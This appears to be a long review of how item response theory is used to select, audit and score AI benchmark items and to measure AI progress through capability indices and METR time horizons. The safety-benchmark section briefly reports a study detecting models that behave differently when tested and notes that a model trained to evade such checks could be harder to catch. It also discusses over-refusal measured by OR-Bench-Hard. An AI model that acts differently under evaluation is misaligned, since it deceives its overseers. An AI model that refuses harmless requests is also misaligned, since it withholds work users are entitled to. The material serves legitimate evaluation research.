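A more basic limit is the number of models. School tests often have thousands of test-takers, but an AI benchmark may have thousands of items and only a hundred models. Takayama and Shimizu found in simulations that the error in an item's estimated parameters shrinks with the square root of the number of models, so halving the error takes four times as many models. Running the same model again doesn't add a new test-taker. In another simulation, *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) compared fits to right-or-wrong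 answers with fits to the models' actual chances of success. The fits to right-or-wrong answers needed at least 64 models to come close to the others in the one-parameter version of item response theory, and 128 in the two-parameter version.

### Rules for keeping items

The simplest rule drops items that almost every model solves. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) removed items with an average accuracy above 95%. In the example with three kinds of items, a test with equal numbers of each would show a gain of 20 points as ability rises from 0 to 1. With the same models, dropping the easy items raises the gain to 29 points, and dropping the flat ones as well raises it to 46.

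Li and colleagues also removed items whose *point-biserial correlation* was below 0.1. This is the correlation between success on the item and the models' total scores:

*r* = (*M*₁ − *M*₀) / *s* × √( *p*(1 − *p*) )

Here *M*₁ is the average total score of the models that solve the item, *M*₀ is the average of those that fail it, *s* is the standard deviation of the total scores and *p* is the share of models that solve the item. The correlation is easy to compute and needs no fitted curve, but it depends on difficulty as well as discrimination. If the solvers average 70% and the others 60%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, the correlation is 0.33 when half the models solve the item. When 98% solve it, the same 10-point gap gives a correlation of 0.09, so the item falls below the cut-off.

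Researchers usually remove items on which all the models got the same result, because those items cannot distinguish the models being compared. Removing items that every model passed loses little information, but an item that every model failed could be the one that distinguishes the next generation from this one. To show when a new model surpasses its predecessors, a test for a dangerous capability needs items that all current models fail.

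The remaining rules use the fitted numbers to select items. A researcher can build a fixed short test from the items with the highest discrimination or information, or have a computer choose each next item based on the model's answers so far.

### Adaptive tests

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, tested the second approach. They fitted the two-parameter version separately to each of six benchmarks, using the results of 102 models. They then tested saved copies of six other models, taken at 61 to 94 points during each model's training. After each answer, their program re-estimated the model's ability and picked the unused item with the most information at that ability. Weak early copies therefore got easier items than later copies did.

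To see whether the scores meant anything outside the test, Hofmann and colleagues used them to predict how the models would rank on a different benchmark of the same skill. The table shows by how many places the predictions were off on average:

| Items used | Random items, scored by accuracy | Random items, scored by ability | Adaptive items, scored by ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
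| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

With 100 items, most of the improvement came from the scoring and only a little from the choice of items. But the choice of items mattered more for steadiness. The measure of how much scores jumped between neighbouring copies was 19.8 for random items scored by accuracy, 17.8 for random items scored by ability, and 6.1 for adaptive items.

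This answers part of an earlier criticism. Other researchers had written of a "false promise" of IRT because short tests built with it gave unstable scores. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) repeats the objection and adds that the fitting takes a lot of computing. Hofmann and colleagues confirmed the instability for two earlier methods, but those methods gave every model the same items. The group's own results suggest that using the same items for every model caused much of the instability.

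Adaptive selection also avoided mislabelled items, which tend to have low discrimination and so are rarely picked. A random set of 100 items from MMLU contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set. In the last 30% of one model's training, accuracy on the benchmark HellaSwag showed no clear rise, but the method's estimate of its ability continued to climb.

The method is less suited to a model that is better than all those in the original fit. The fit gives about the same maximum difficulty to every item that none of the 102 models solved, so it doesn't show which of those items are harder. A company measuring a record-breaking model therefore gets the least help from the fitted numbers, though it has the greatest need for a reliable upper range. Hofmann and colleagues recommend refitting regularly with new models.

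Li and colleagues tested finished models on a larger scale, using the three-parameter version and more than 3,000 models from a public leaderboard. They estimated the item parameters on 90% of the models and tested the rest. Their program stopped each test once it had given at least 30 items and the standard error of the ability estimate had fallen below a set level. At each step, it picked at random from the five most informative items so that the same few items would not appear in every test.

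On HellaSwag, which has 5,600 items, an adaptive test averaging 41 items estimated ability with an average error of 0.157 units, compared with 0.240 for 100 random items. On TruthfulQA, 48 adaptive items gave an error of 0.064, compared with 0.103. The adaptive test has a smaller advantage in reconstructing ordinary accuracy. On HellaSwag it was off by 2.0 points and the random items by 2.4, while on TruthfulQA the random items were slightly better. On WinoGrande both were off by almost 5 points. Like other small subsets, these tests are too imprecise to show which of two leading models is ahead when they differ by a point.

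Ranking models by ability instead of accuracy also changed their order. On WinoGrande, two models that both scored 83.3% had estimated abilities of 1.2 and 0.6, because the first had solved more of the hard, discriminating items. Between 23% and 31% of models moved by more than ten places, depending on the benchmark, although ten places is a small change in a list of thousands.

Li and colleagues gave some evidence that the new order is better. They split WinoGrande's items at random into halves and ranked the models on each half. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.943 when models were ranked by accuracy and 0.981 when they were ranked by ability. On other benchmarks the improvement was 0.01 or less. Rankings on MMLU's college and high school chemistry questions had a correlation of 0.439 by accuracy and 0.904 by ability. Agreement between related tests is stronger evidence than agreement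 between halves of one test, because a flaw that both halves share can also make them agree.

### Is choosing better than drawing at random?

Several later studies found that informed selection helps most when the test is very small. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) compared selection methods on AIR-Bench 2024, a safety benchmark. Adaptive selection did best with few items, but random selection did as well by about 50 items. The benchmark has few highly discriminating items, so a selection method soon uses them up, while a larger random sample includes many of them anyway. In *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026), neither of two selection rules reliably beat random selection at any test size. However, the reference ranking came from the same fitted curves that scored the subsets, which made it easier for random selection to do well.

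These results agree with Yauney and colleagues' earlier finding that, at around 250 questions, random selection did about as well as other methods. A researcher who can run a few hundred items therefore gains little precision from selecting them another way, and gives up the guarantee that a random sample represents the whole benchmark.

### Auditing questions with IRT

An item with low or negative discrimination may have a wrong answer key. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) used discrimination to look for errors in seven benchmarks with 20,986 items. They tested 114 models from 2023 to 2026, chosen so that no two had nearly the same pattern of right and wrong answers.

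Land and Bikel used the four-parameter version and fitted each item's curve twice, once with a ceiling of 1, where a sufficiently able model would always match the official answer, and once with a ceiling of 0, where it never would. If the second curve fitted better, stronger models were less likely to match the official answer, and Land and Bikel flagged the item as suspect. They flagged 874 items, about 5% of those fitted. In one, a question about business etiquette in Japan, the official "better" answer stated that women are expected to lead meetings.

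Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% were mislabelled, leaving aside questions with no single best answer. Of all 874 items on the list, 81% were either mislabelled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the items not on the list. Simply picking the items with the lowest discrimination worked as well for about the first 100, but its precision fell to 72.5% for the first 200. The method behind the list needs many models. Its precision in the first 100 was 98% with all 114 models, 90% with 29 and 71% with only seven.

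These figures depend on the judgement of GPT‑5.4, which combined the opinions of several strong models because nobody could check 20,000 items by hand. The suspect items are also ones on which strong models disagree with the answer key, so the judge and the method partly rely on the same evidence. Removing GPT‑5.4 from the group of 114 left the results almost unchanged, but that does not remove errors that strong models share.

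Land and Bikel also describe sound items that end up on the list. If weak models guess and strong models all choose the same plausible wrong answer, the item's curve looks just like a mislabelled item's. They therefore recommend using the list to decide which items people should review first. Deleting everything on it would raise the strongest models' scores, because it contains only items on which those models lose points. OpenAI's first audit of SWE-bench Verified was one-sided in the same way.

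The list also raised suspicions about Skywork-Reward V2, a model that grades other models' answers. It agreed with the official answer on 78% of the apparently mislabelled preference questions, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have trained on data that overlaps with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it to them. The developers have not published the training data, which could settle this.

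### Safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied IRT to safety tests, which measure how a model behaves as well as what it can do. They collected answers from up to 192 models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 items. Five benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests. Another, OR-Bench-Hard, rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. The last two test truthfulness and how models handle health questions.

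Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately and examined how these abilities vary together across models. A single shared factor explained 47% of the variation, and three factors explained 77%. They call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but treat these names as labels, not proven traits.

For each factor, they built a fixed test of 25 items and tried it on models not used to select the items. The test for refusal strictness had an average error of 0.047, compared with 0.062 for 25 random items. For truthfulness the errors were 0.041 and 0.048, and for contextual harm they were nearly equal, at 0.065 and 0.067. On three individual benchmarks, ten adaptively chosen items had errors 18% to 34% lower than ten random ones. With 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

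IRT can also help detect a model that behaves differently when it is being tested. A model that fails easy items and passes hard ones has an improbable pattern of answers, even if its total score is ordinary. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried out a check for such patterns by instructing models to be as cautious as possible during a test of harmful requests, either throughout or only on some items. The check flagged at least 90% of the runs with caution on only some items, while wrongly flagging 10% of ordinary runs. It flagged only 35% of the runs with caution throughout, because the answers looked like those of a consistently stricter model. Comparing each model's ability with an earlier estimate closed most of this gap, and the two checks together caught 94% to 97%. However, these models were following an instruction, and a model trained to evade such checks could be much harder to catch.

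### The luck of the most discriminating items

Picking the items with the highest estimated discrimination has the same flaw as reporting the best of ten comparisons. With about a hundred models, results on some items will by chance closely match the models' order of ability. In the extreme case, all models above a certain ability pass an item and all those below fail. The best-fitting curve is then a vertical step, and the estimate of discrimination grows without limit.

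Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the effect by randomly splitting their models into two halves. They fitted each half separately, picked the 25 most discriminating items in the first, and checked them in the second. On average, the items kept 28% of their discrimination on the refusal benchmark AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. Peak information is proportional to the square of discrimination, so an item that keeps 28% of its discrimination keeps about 8% of its peak information.

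The remedy is to assume that extreme values are unlikely, which lowers the highest estimates. With this change, the items kept 68% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench. This reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, so a short test is still less precise than it appears. Researchers can find the true precision by testing the chosen items on models they did not use to choose them, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, Hofmann and colleagues, and Li and colleagues did.

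### Dependence on the group of models

If the IRT curves were exactly right, an item's discrimination would not depend on which models took the test, apart from the choice of scale. In practice the curves are approximate, and testing a group of models gives almost no evidence about items that are far too hard or far too easy for them.

*LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) reports that English reading test items aimed at intermediate learners had an average discrimination of 0.414, compared with 0.239 for items aimed at the most advanced learners. Both the items and the learners differ between levels, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the learners.

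Dropping items with low discrimination can change the balance of subjects in a test. Takayama and Shimizu fitted each of MMLU's 57 subjects separately, using 6,544 model entries from two public collections of results. The estimated discrimination was zero for 121 of 270 items in high school mathematics and 58 of 100 in college mathematics, but only 5 of 193 in high school government and politics. Many of these items were hard for the models in the collections, so they might separate stronger models well.

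To find out, researchers would need stronger models' answers to each question, but evaluators rarely release results in that detail. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls for making such releases standard and introduces OpenEval, a public archive with more than 10 million individual answers from 444 models.

To test how well fitted items carry over to other models, Li and colleagues fitted the items of ARC, a science benchmark, to models released before May 2024 and used them to measure later ones. The average error in ability rose from 0.084 to 0.126 units. When they instead held back a whole family of models with a different design, it rose only to 0.091. Fitted items therefore transfer fairly well between similar models, with some loss over time. Both groups of models are now old, so the test can't show how well items fitted in 2024 would measure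 the much stronger models of late 2026.

### Items in translation

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested about 100 models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters, on translated versions of two benchmarks. MGSM has 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages, and they selected 400 exam questions in seven languages from Global MMLU. They fitted the IRT curves separately for each language.

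The items' order of difficulty was moderately stable across languages, but their order of discrimination was not. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (the same order in every language), difficulty scored 0.53 on MGSM and discrimination 0.19. Dhar and colleagues also refitted the curves on separate halves of the models within each language and found strong agreement between the halves, so noise alone does not explain the difference.

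Translation often changed even the difficulty of items. After adjusting for some languages being harder for models overall, 48% of the MGSM items and 32% of the MMLU items were significantly harder or easier in translation than in English. Across both benchmarks, the average shift changed a model's chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points.

Dhar and colleagues then kept the half of the items with the most information and checked whether it ranked new models in the same order as the full test in the same language. The table shows the median rank correlations:

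| Rule for choosing half the items | MGSM | Global MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difficulty only (one-parameter) | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Difficulty and discrimination (two-parameter) | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Difficulty, discrimination and guessing (three-parameter) | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Random items | about 0.96 | about 0.70 |

The MMLU sets average about 67 questions, so a perfect 1.00 from half of one looks too good. In the other rows, which are more informative, choosing items by discrimination beat choosing them at random on MMLU but not on MGSM, and adding the guessing parameter removed the advantage. With so few items and models, each extra parameter adds noise to the selection.

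### When models have more than one ability

The two-parameter version assumes that a model with higher ability has a better chance on every item and that, among models of equal ability, success on one item is independent of success on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that the second assumption often fails because items share a passage or can be solved with the same trick. A group of near-duplicates can then look highly discriminating mainly because results on them are correlated.

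When a test measures several skills, an item may have a low correlation with the total because it measures one of the less common ones. Among the safety benchmarks, models that refused more harmful requests on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to do worse on OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. If a researcher pooled all eight benchmarks and dropped the items with the lowest correlations with the total, many of the OR-Bench-Hard items would probably be dropped first, since refusing earns credit on most of the other items. A model that refused everything would then score very well on the remaining items. A researcher can reduce this risk by fitting each benchmark or skill separately, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did. Hofmann and colleagues also tried one fit for all six of their benchmarks and fits with several abilities, but both worked less well than fitting one ability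 per benchmark.

Two models with similar scores on a benchmark can fail on entirely different items. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,348 models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard. On Web of Lies, a task with yes-or-no answers, one model got all 122 items right where the answer was "Yes" and none of the 128 where it was "No". Another did the reverse, so the two models scored 49% and 51%. A researcher who kept more "Yes" items than "No" items would rank the first model ahead.

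Luo and colleagues extended the one-parameter version so that each model could do better or worse depending on which answer was correct. In their example, a version of Microsoft's Phi-3 solved 3,253 items and a version of DeepSeek R1 solved 3,239, but on 2,158 items only one of the two was right. When they removed the estimated effect of the correct answer from the scores, the Phi model fell from 396th place to 814th and the DeepSeek model rose from 344th to 97th. These moves were unusually large, as the median model moved 61 places.

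The adjusted ranking is not necessarily right. In a separate experiment with 17 models, Luo and colleagues compared rankings based on the letter of the chosen option with rankings based on its full text. The correlation between the two fell from 0.98 to 0.88 after they adjusted for the letters. The adjustment had apparently removed some real differences in skill along with the models' habits. Researchers who adjust or select items in this way therefore need an outside check, such as performance on the tasks people will use the models for, because a better-fitting curve does not show which differences between models should count.

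## Combined capability indices and the measured speed of progress

Because evaluators rarely release models' answers to individual questions, researchers have also fitted item response theory curves to average scores on whole benchmarks. This gives each model a single capability number, which researchers can track across models over time to measure how fast AI is improving. Changing the benchmarks can change the measured speed while barely changing the models' ranking.

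### One scale for models and benchmarks

No single benchmark can track progress for long. OpenAI's early model GPT‑2 and its predecessor would both score 0% on FrontierMath, while o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore put models and benchmarks on one scale. They assume that a model's expected score is

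score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, and *D* and *α* are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. This is the two-parameter formula with a whole benchmark in place of an item and the slope in place of discrimination.

A combined index can compare two models that have no benchmark in common by using other models that took several. Suppose *α* is 2 on both an easy benchmark and a hard one. On the easy benchmark, an old model scores 50% and a middling model scores 88%, which puts them one unit apart. On the hard benchmark, the middling model scores 12% and a new model scores 50%, which puts them another unit apart. The new model is then two units above the old one, although they never took the same benchmark.

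With real data, a program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the published ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because such models do little to link the rest of the data.

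The researchers fixed the scale's zero and unit by using WinoGrande as an anchor, setting its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT‑4 scores 1.60, GPT‑4o 1.77 and GPT‑5 2.65. Among models that set a new record on release, scores rose by an average of 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

The estimates are least certain for the newest and hardest benchmarks, on which most models score near zero. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are. To get error bars for a model's capability, they moved the estimate up or down until the fit's total error had grown by 5%. These bars show how tightly the scores constrain the estimate, but they are not confidence intervals.

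### Changing the anchor and the benchmarks

Ho and colleagues refitted the scale with other benchmarks as the anchor, and the estimates changed very little. This is expected, because changing the anchor, like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit, multiplies every yearly gain by the same number. It therefore doesn't affect whether measured progress has sped up.

As a harder test, Ho and colleagues randomly dropped some benchmarks, refitted the scale and repeated this 100 times. The median growth rate was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the rates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. The measured average rate of progress over the whole period is therefore fairly insensitive to random omissions. But people who build an index do not choose benchmarks at random, and every subset came from one collection that probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

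They also looked for signs that companies tune their models to the benchmarks they advertise. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight leading developers had ever publicly reported a score on it. They compared nine of these benchmarks with ten that no developer had reported, all from 2024 or later. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported ones, about a fifth of a year's progress. Random divisions of the same benchmarks often produced differences as large, so the result was not statistically significant.

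This is weak evidence against widespread tuning. Nineteen benchmarks are too few to detect a modest effect, and the definition treats a test that one company mentioned once like a test that every company trains for. The individual scores show that developers have different strengths. Anthropic's Claude models scored higher than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and lower on GeoBench, a test with images, while Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench. Adding coding benchmarks would therefore raise Claude models relative to Gemini models. Unlike Lin and Lin's method, this method does not reduce the weight of similar benchmarks.

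### Epoch AI's Bayesian revision

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of this scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In 2026 it uses a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for every model and benchmark. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version:

| | Ho and colleagues | Current ECI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scale | WinoGrande has difficulty 0 and slope 1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT‑5 scores 150 |
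| Models included | Scores on at least four benchmarks | At least four scores between 10% and 90% |
| Noise in scores | The same everywhere | Differs by benchmark and shrinks near 0% and 100% |
| Uncertainty | Change that raises the total error by 5% | Range with a 90% probability of containing the value |

The new treatment of noise changes how much each score counts. In the original version, missing a score by five points mattered equally at 50% and at 95%. In the current version, the expected noise at 95% is less than half that at 50%, so a miss near the top counts for more. Benchmarks with erratic results also count for less than consistent ones.

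The same progress can raise scores on two benchmarks by very different amounts. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty in the index, but their estimated slopes differ. A model has to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT‑5 have no uncertainty by definition, so every other model's range describes its position relative to those two. Like standard errors, these ranges do not include uncertainty from the choice of benchmarks.

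### The same order at a different speed

Three models released a year apart could get these scores on two different baskets of tests:

| | First model | Second model | Third model | Slope ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basket A | 100 | 110 | 120 | 10/10 = 1 |
| Basket B | 100 | 108 | 124 | 16/8 = 2 |

Both baskets rank the models in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1. The ordinary correlation between the two rows, which also reflects the distances between scores, is 0.98. But a researcher using basket A would report steady progress, while one using basket B would report that the speed of progress had doubled.

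The formula that turns scores into capability can have a similar effect. Suppose three yearly models score 50%, 73% and 88% on one benchmark:

| How the researcher converts scores | Slope ratio |
| --- | --- |
| Use the percentages directly | 0.65 |
| S-curve that approaches 100% quickly, 1 − exp(−exp(*x*)) | 0.76 |
| Standard S-curve, as in the ECI | 1.00 |
| S-curve that approaches 100% slowly, exp(−exp(−*x*)) | 1.14 |

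Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that the ECI's distances depend on this choice of curve as well as on the data. Other curves can fit the benchmark scores about as well. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem, since a different curve would mostly change the gaps between neighbouring models without changing the overall picture. Lewis sees a larger problem in the assumption that the same curve fits every benchmark, because the method relies on that assumption to distinguish improvements in the models from changes in the tests.

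In the economics paper *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) measured how fast the price of AI services is falling. Zhu combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores, then estimated how the list price per token changed from month to month for models of equal capability. The index covers text and code models sold to programmers. It does not measure what customers pay after discounts or how fast models are improving.

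Zhu's capability scale relies on ten benchmarks to connect older models with newer ones. Nine had enough data to check whether models from different years did better or worse than their overall capability predicted, and six of those failed the check. Contamination could explain the failures, but so could other differences between models from different years. Removing the six benchmarks hardly changed the order of the 496 models compared (rank correlation 0.998). The estimated fall in price changed much more, by an amount that depended on how Zhu handled the error in the capability estimates. The rates are in log points a year, so 0.89 means a fall of 59% a year and 0.38 a fall of 32%.

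| Treatment of error in capability | All ten | Without the six | Difference (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore it | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.51 (0.30 to 0.74) |
| Pull uncertain models towards the average for their release period | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.59) |
| Draw 20 plausible values for each model (planned in advance) | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.17 (−0.32 to 0.67) |

The change could be zero under the method Zhu planned in advance. That method is known to make the link between capability and price look weaker than it is. Zhu doesn't know which of the three treatments is right.

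The average price of models on sale rose slightly during the study, so the whole estimated fall comes from newer models offering more capability for similar money. The value of that extra capability depends on how much more buyers pay for each unit of it. When Zhu ignored the error in capability, removing the six benchmarks cut this premium by about half, while the average gain in capability changed only from 1.48 to 1.55 standard deviations. The study therefore shows that a result based on distances between models can change substantially even when their ranking stays nearly the same, but it does not show a change that large in the measured growth of capability itself.

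### Has progress sped up?

Ho and colleagues also tested whether progress on their scale had changed speed. They fitted two straight lines to the record-setting models, and the best fit had the slope changing in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 afterwards. The ratio of the two slopes is 1.95, just under the threshold of 2 that they had set for reporting an acceleration. Anthropic uses a similar ratio, calculated from its own AECI, in its safety policy.

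A slope ratio is less certain than either of its slopes. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random, the overall growth rate varied by about 20% in either direction. If the two slopes varied that much independently, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to 2.9. Their program also detected an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data where progress never sped up. They recommend using the program as an alarm that prompts further investigation.

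Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures of progress: the ECI; an index of mathematics benchmarks; an index built from WeirdML's second version; and the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and checked which best predicted the results of later models. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best description was one line for ordinary models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

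WeirdML showed no acceleration, so someone who had only that test would have concluded that progress was steady. The test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained for such conditions. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically, so developers can train models by trial and error. Epoch AI also notes that WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change would be hard to detect.

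Agreement among the other three measures is also weaker evidence than it looks, since they test overlapping skills. Lewis adds that benchmark makers try to build tests that distinguish between current models, so a change in how they build tests could look like a change in the models. If this affected the ECI and the time horizon, both could show an acceleration in 2024 even if the models did not improve faster. Epoch AI's explanation is at least as plausible, because reasoning models brought a real change in training at about that time.

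### METR's time horizon

The evaluation non-profit METR (2026) measures capability in units of human working time. It times professional engineers on software tasks, such as writing a function or training a small AI model, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the engineers' times on successful attempts, which reduces the effect of one very slow attempt. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in half of its attempts, however long the model itself takes.

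METR's original method fits a curve to each model's results:

ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = *α* − *β* log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the chance that the model completes a task that takes people *t* minutes, and *α* and *β* are fitted for that model. Setting *p* to one half gives a horizon of 2 to the power *α*/*β* minutes. If *α* is 3 and *β* is 0.5, the horizon is 64 minutes, and the model should complete about 62% of 32-minute tasks and 38% of 128-minute tasks.

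The formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rose for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so equal multiples do not always represent equal progress. Their curve also predicted results on held-out tasks better than the formula did. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

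Measuring progress in hours or in doublings makes an even larger difference to how fast it looks. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of about 12. Lewis points out that if capability rose in proportion to hours, this one step would be larger than all the progress before it. Measured in doublings, the step is a little more than one, compared with more than six between the original GPT‑4 and Opus 4.5.

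### A new set of tasks

In January 2026 METR enlarged its test from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, and changed the definition or estimated human time of 53 others. METR removed or changed tasks mainly because they were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on. It also switched to different testing software, which it thinks had a smaller effect on the results than the tasks did. The table shows the seven models with both an old and a new estimate in METR's comparison:

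| Model | Horizon on the old tasks | Horizon on the new tasks | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT‑4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT‑4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | +18% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT‑5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
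| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

The seven models rank in the same order on both sets of tasks, but the gaps between them differ. GPT‑5's horizon was 16 times that of the November 2023 version of GPT‑4 on the old tasks (four doublings) and 59 times on the new ones (almost six doublings).

The measured speed of progress changed as well:

| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
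| --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figures since 2019 agree partly because METR did not retest GPT‑2, GPT‑3 and GPT‑3.5, and used their old estimates in both trends. The pace since 2024 was 1.8 times the pace since 2019 on the old tasks and 2.2 times on the new ones. These ratios don't quite compare the pace before and after 2024, because the longer period includes the shorter one. Still, by this measure, the pace at least doubled on the new tasks but not on the old ones.

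METR noted that the new doubling time since 2023 lies within the old estimate's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. This agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because the interval allows for drawing an entirely new set of tasks, whereas METR kept most of the old ones. METR concluded that the trend is "somewhat sensitive to task composition" and that the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It attributed this to having no rigid rule for selecting tasks.

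### Too few long tasks

A model's time horizon is hard to measure when it is longer than most of the test tasks. METR's old set had 14 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and the new one has 31. The additional long tasks lowered the upper end of Opus 4.5's confidence interval from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and had to estimate the rest.

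By February 2026 the new tasks were already becoming too easy. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is so high because few tasks are long enough for the model to fail consistently. Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and the model completed 14 of them at least some of the time.

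Estimates based on few tasks are imprecise, as a rough calculation shows. A success rate of 50% on 31 tasks has a standard error of 9 percentage points, so its 95% confidence interval extends about 18 points either way. If success falls by 10 points each time the length of a task doubles, those 18 points correspond to 1.8 doublings, or a factor of about 3.4. If a model's success rate is estimated to be 50% on tasks that take 12 hours, the range around that length would then be roughly 3.5 to 41 hours. Results on shorter tasks narrow this range somewhat, but errors in estimating how long the tasks take humans widen it.

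The same shortage affected Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model from Anthropic. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR's plot ended with a Mythos model in May 2026. A more capable model fails fewer of the existing tasks, and without failures there is little data to locate the point where the fitted curve drops to a success rate of one half. A very wide range then mainly reflects a shortage of tasks rather than erratic behaviour by the model.

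### Levels and doubling times

Errors in the human completion times affect the estimate of a model's time horizon more than they affect the trend over time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous outside analyst ErnestScribbler, reworked METR's calculation. METR averages the successful human attempts and treats the result as exact. The new analysis accounted for failed attempts, tasks with few attempts and tasks that no person had completed.

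The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed more. Accounting for failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

If every human completion time is recorded at half its true value, every time horizon is halved too, and the number of doublings between two models stays the same. The trend changes only if the error differs between short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler points out that this could happen if METR gave the harder tasks to better engineers, which the available data could not rule out. If ordinary engineers would need twice as long for the long tasks but the same time for the short ones, a measured rise of six doublings should have been seven, and the true doubling time would be about 14% shorter.

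ErnestScribbler's reanalysis varied the human times, so its results do not conflict with the effect of METR's new tasks. The doubling time is robust to the kinds of error in the human times that ErnestScribbler could test, but it still depends on which tasks METR includes.

### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026 METR published a larger revision. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tested public models on skills that matter for speeding up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones and found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

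METR also added open-ended tasks that require judgement, and models did worse on these than on coding. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The results fit Epoch AI's warning that the acceleration might be limited to work that a computer can check.

Newsroom America gives the doubling time in the original plot as four months, but when METR introduced the plot in March 2025, it reported seven months for the period since 2019. Four months is close to the 131 days that METR later calculated for models since 2023 on the new tasks. A reader comparing seven months with four months could therefore conclude that the speed of AI progress had changed, when the difference could come from the period and tasks measured.

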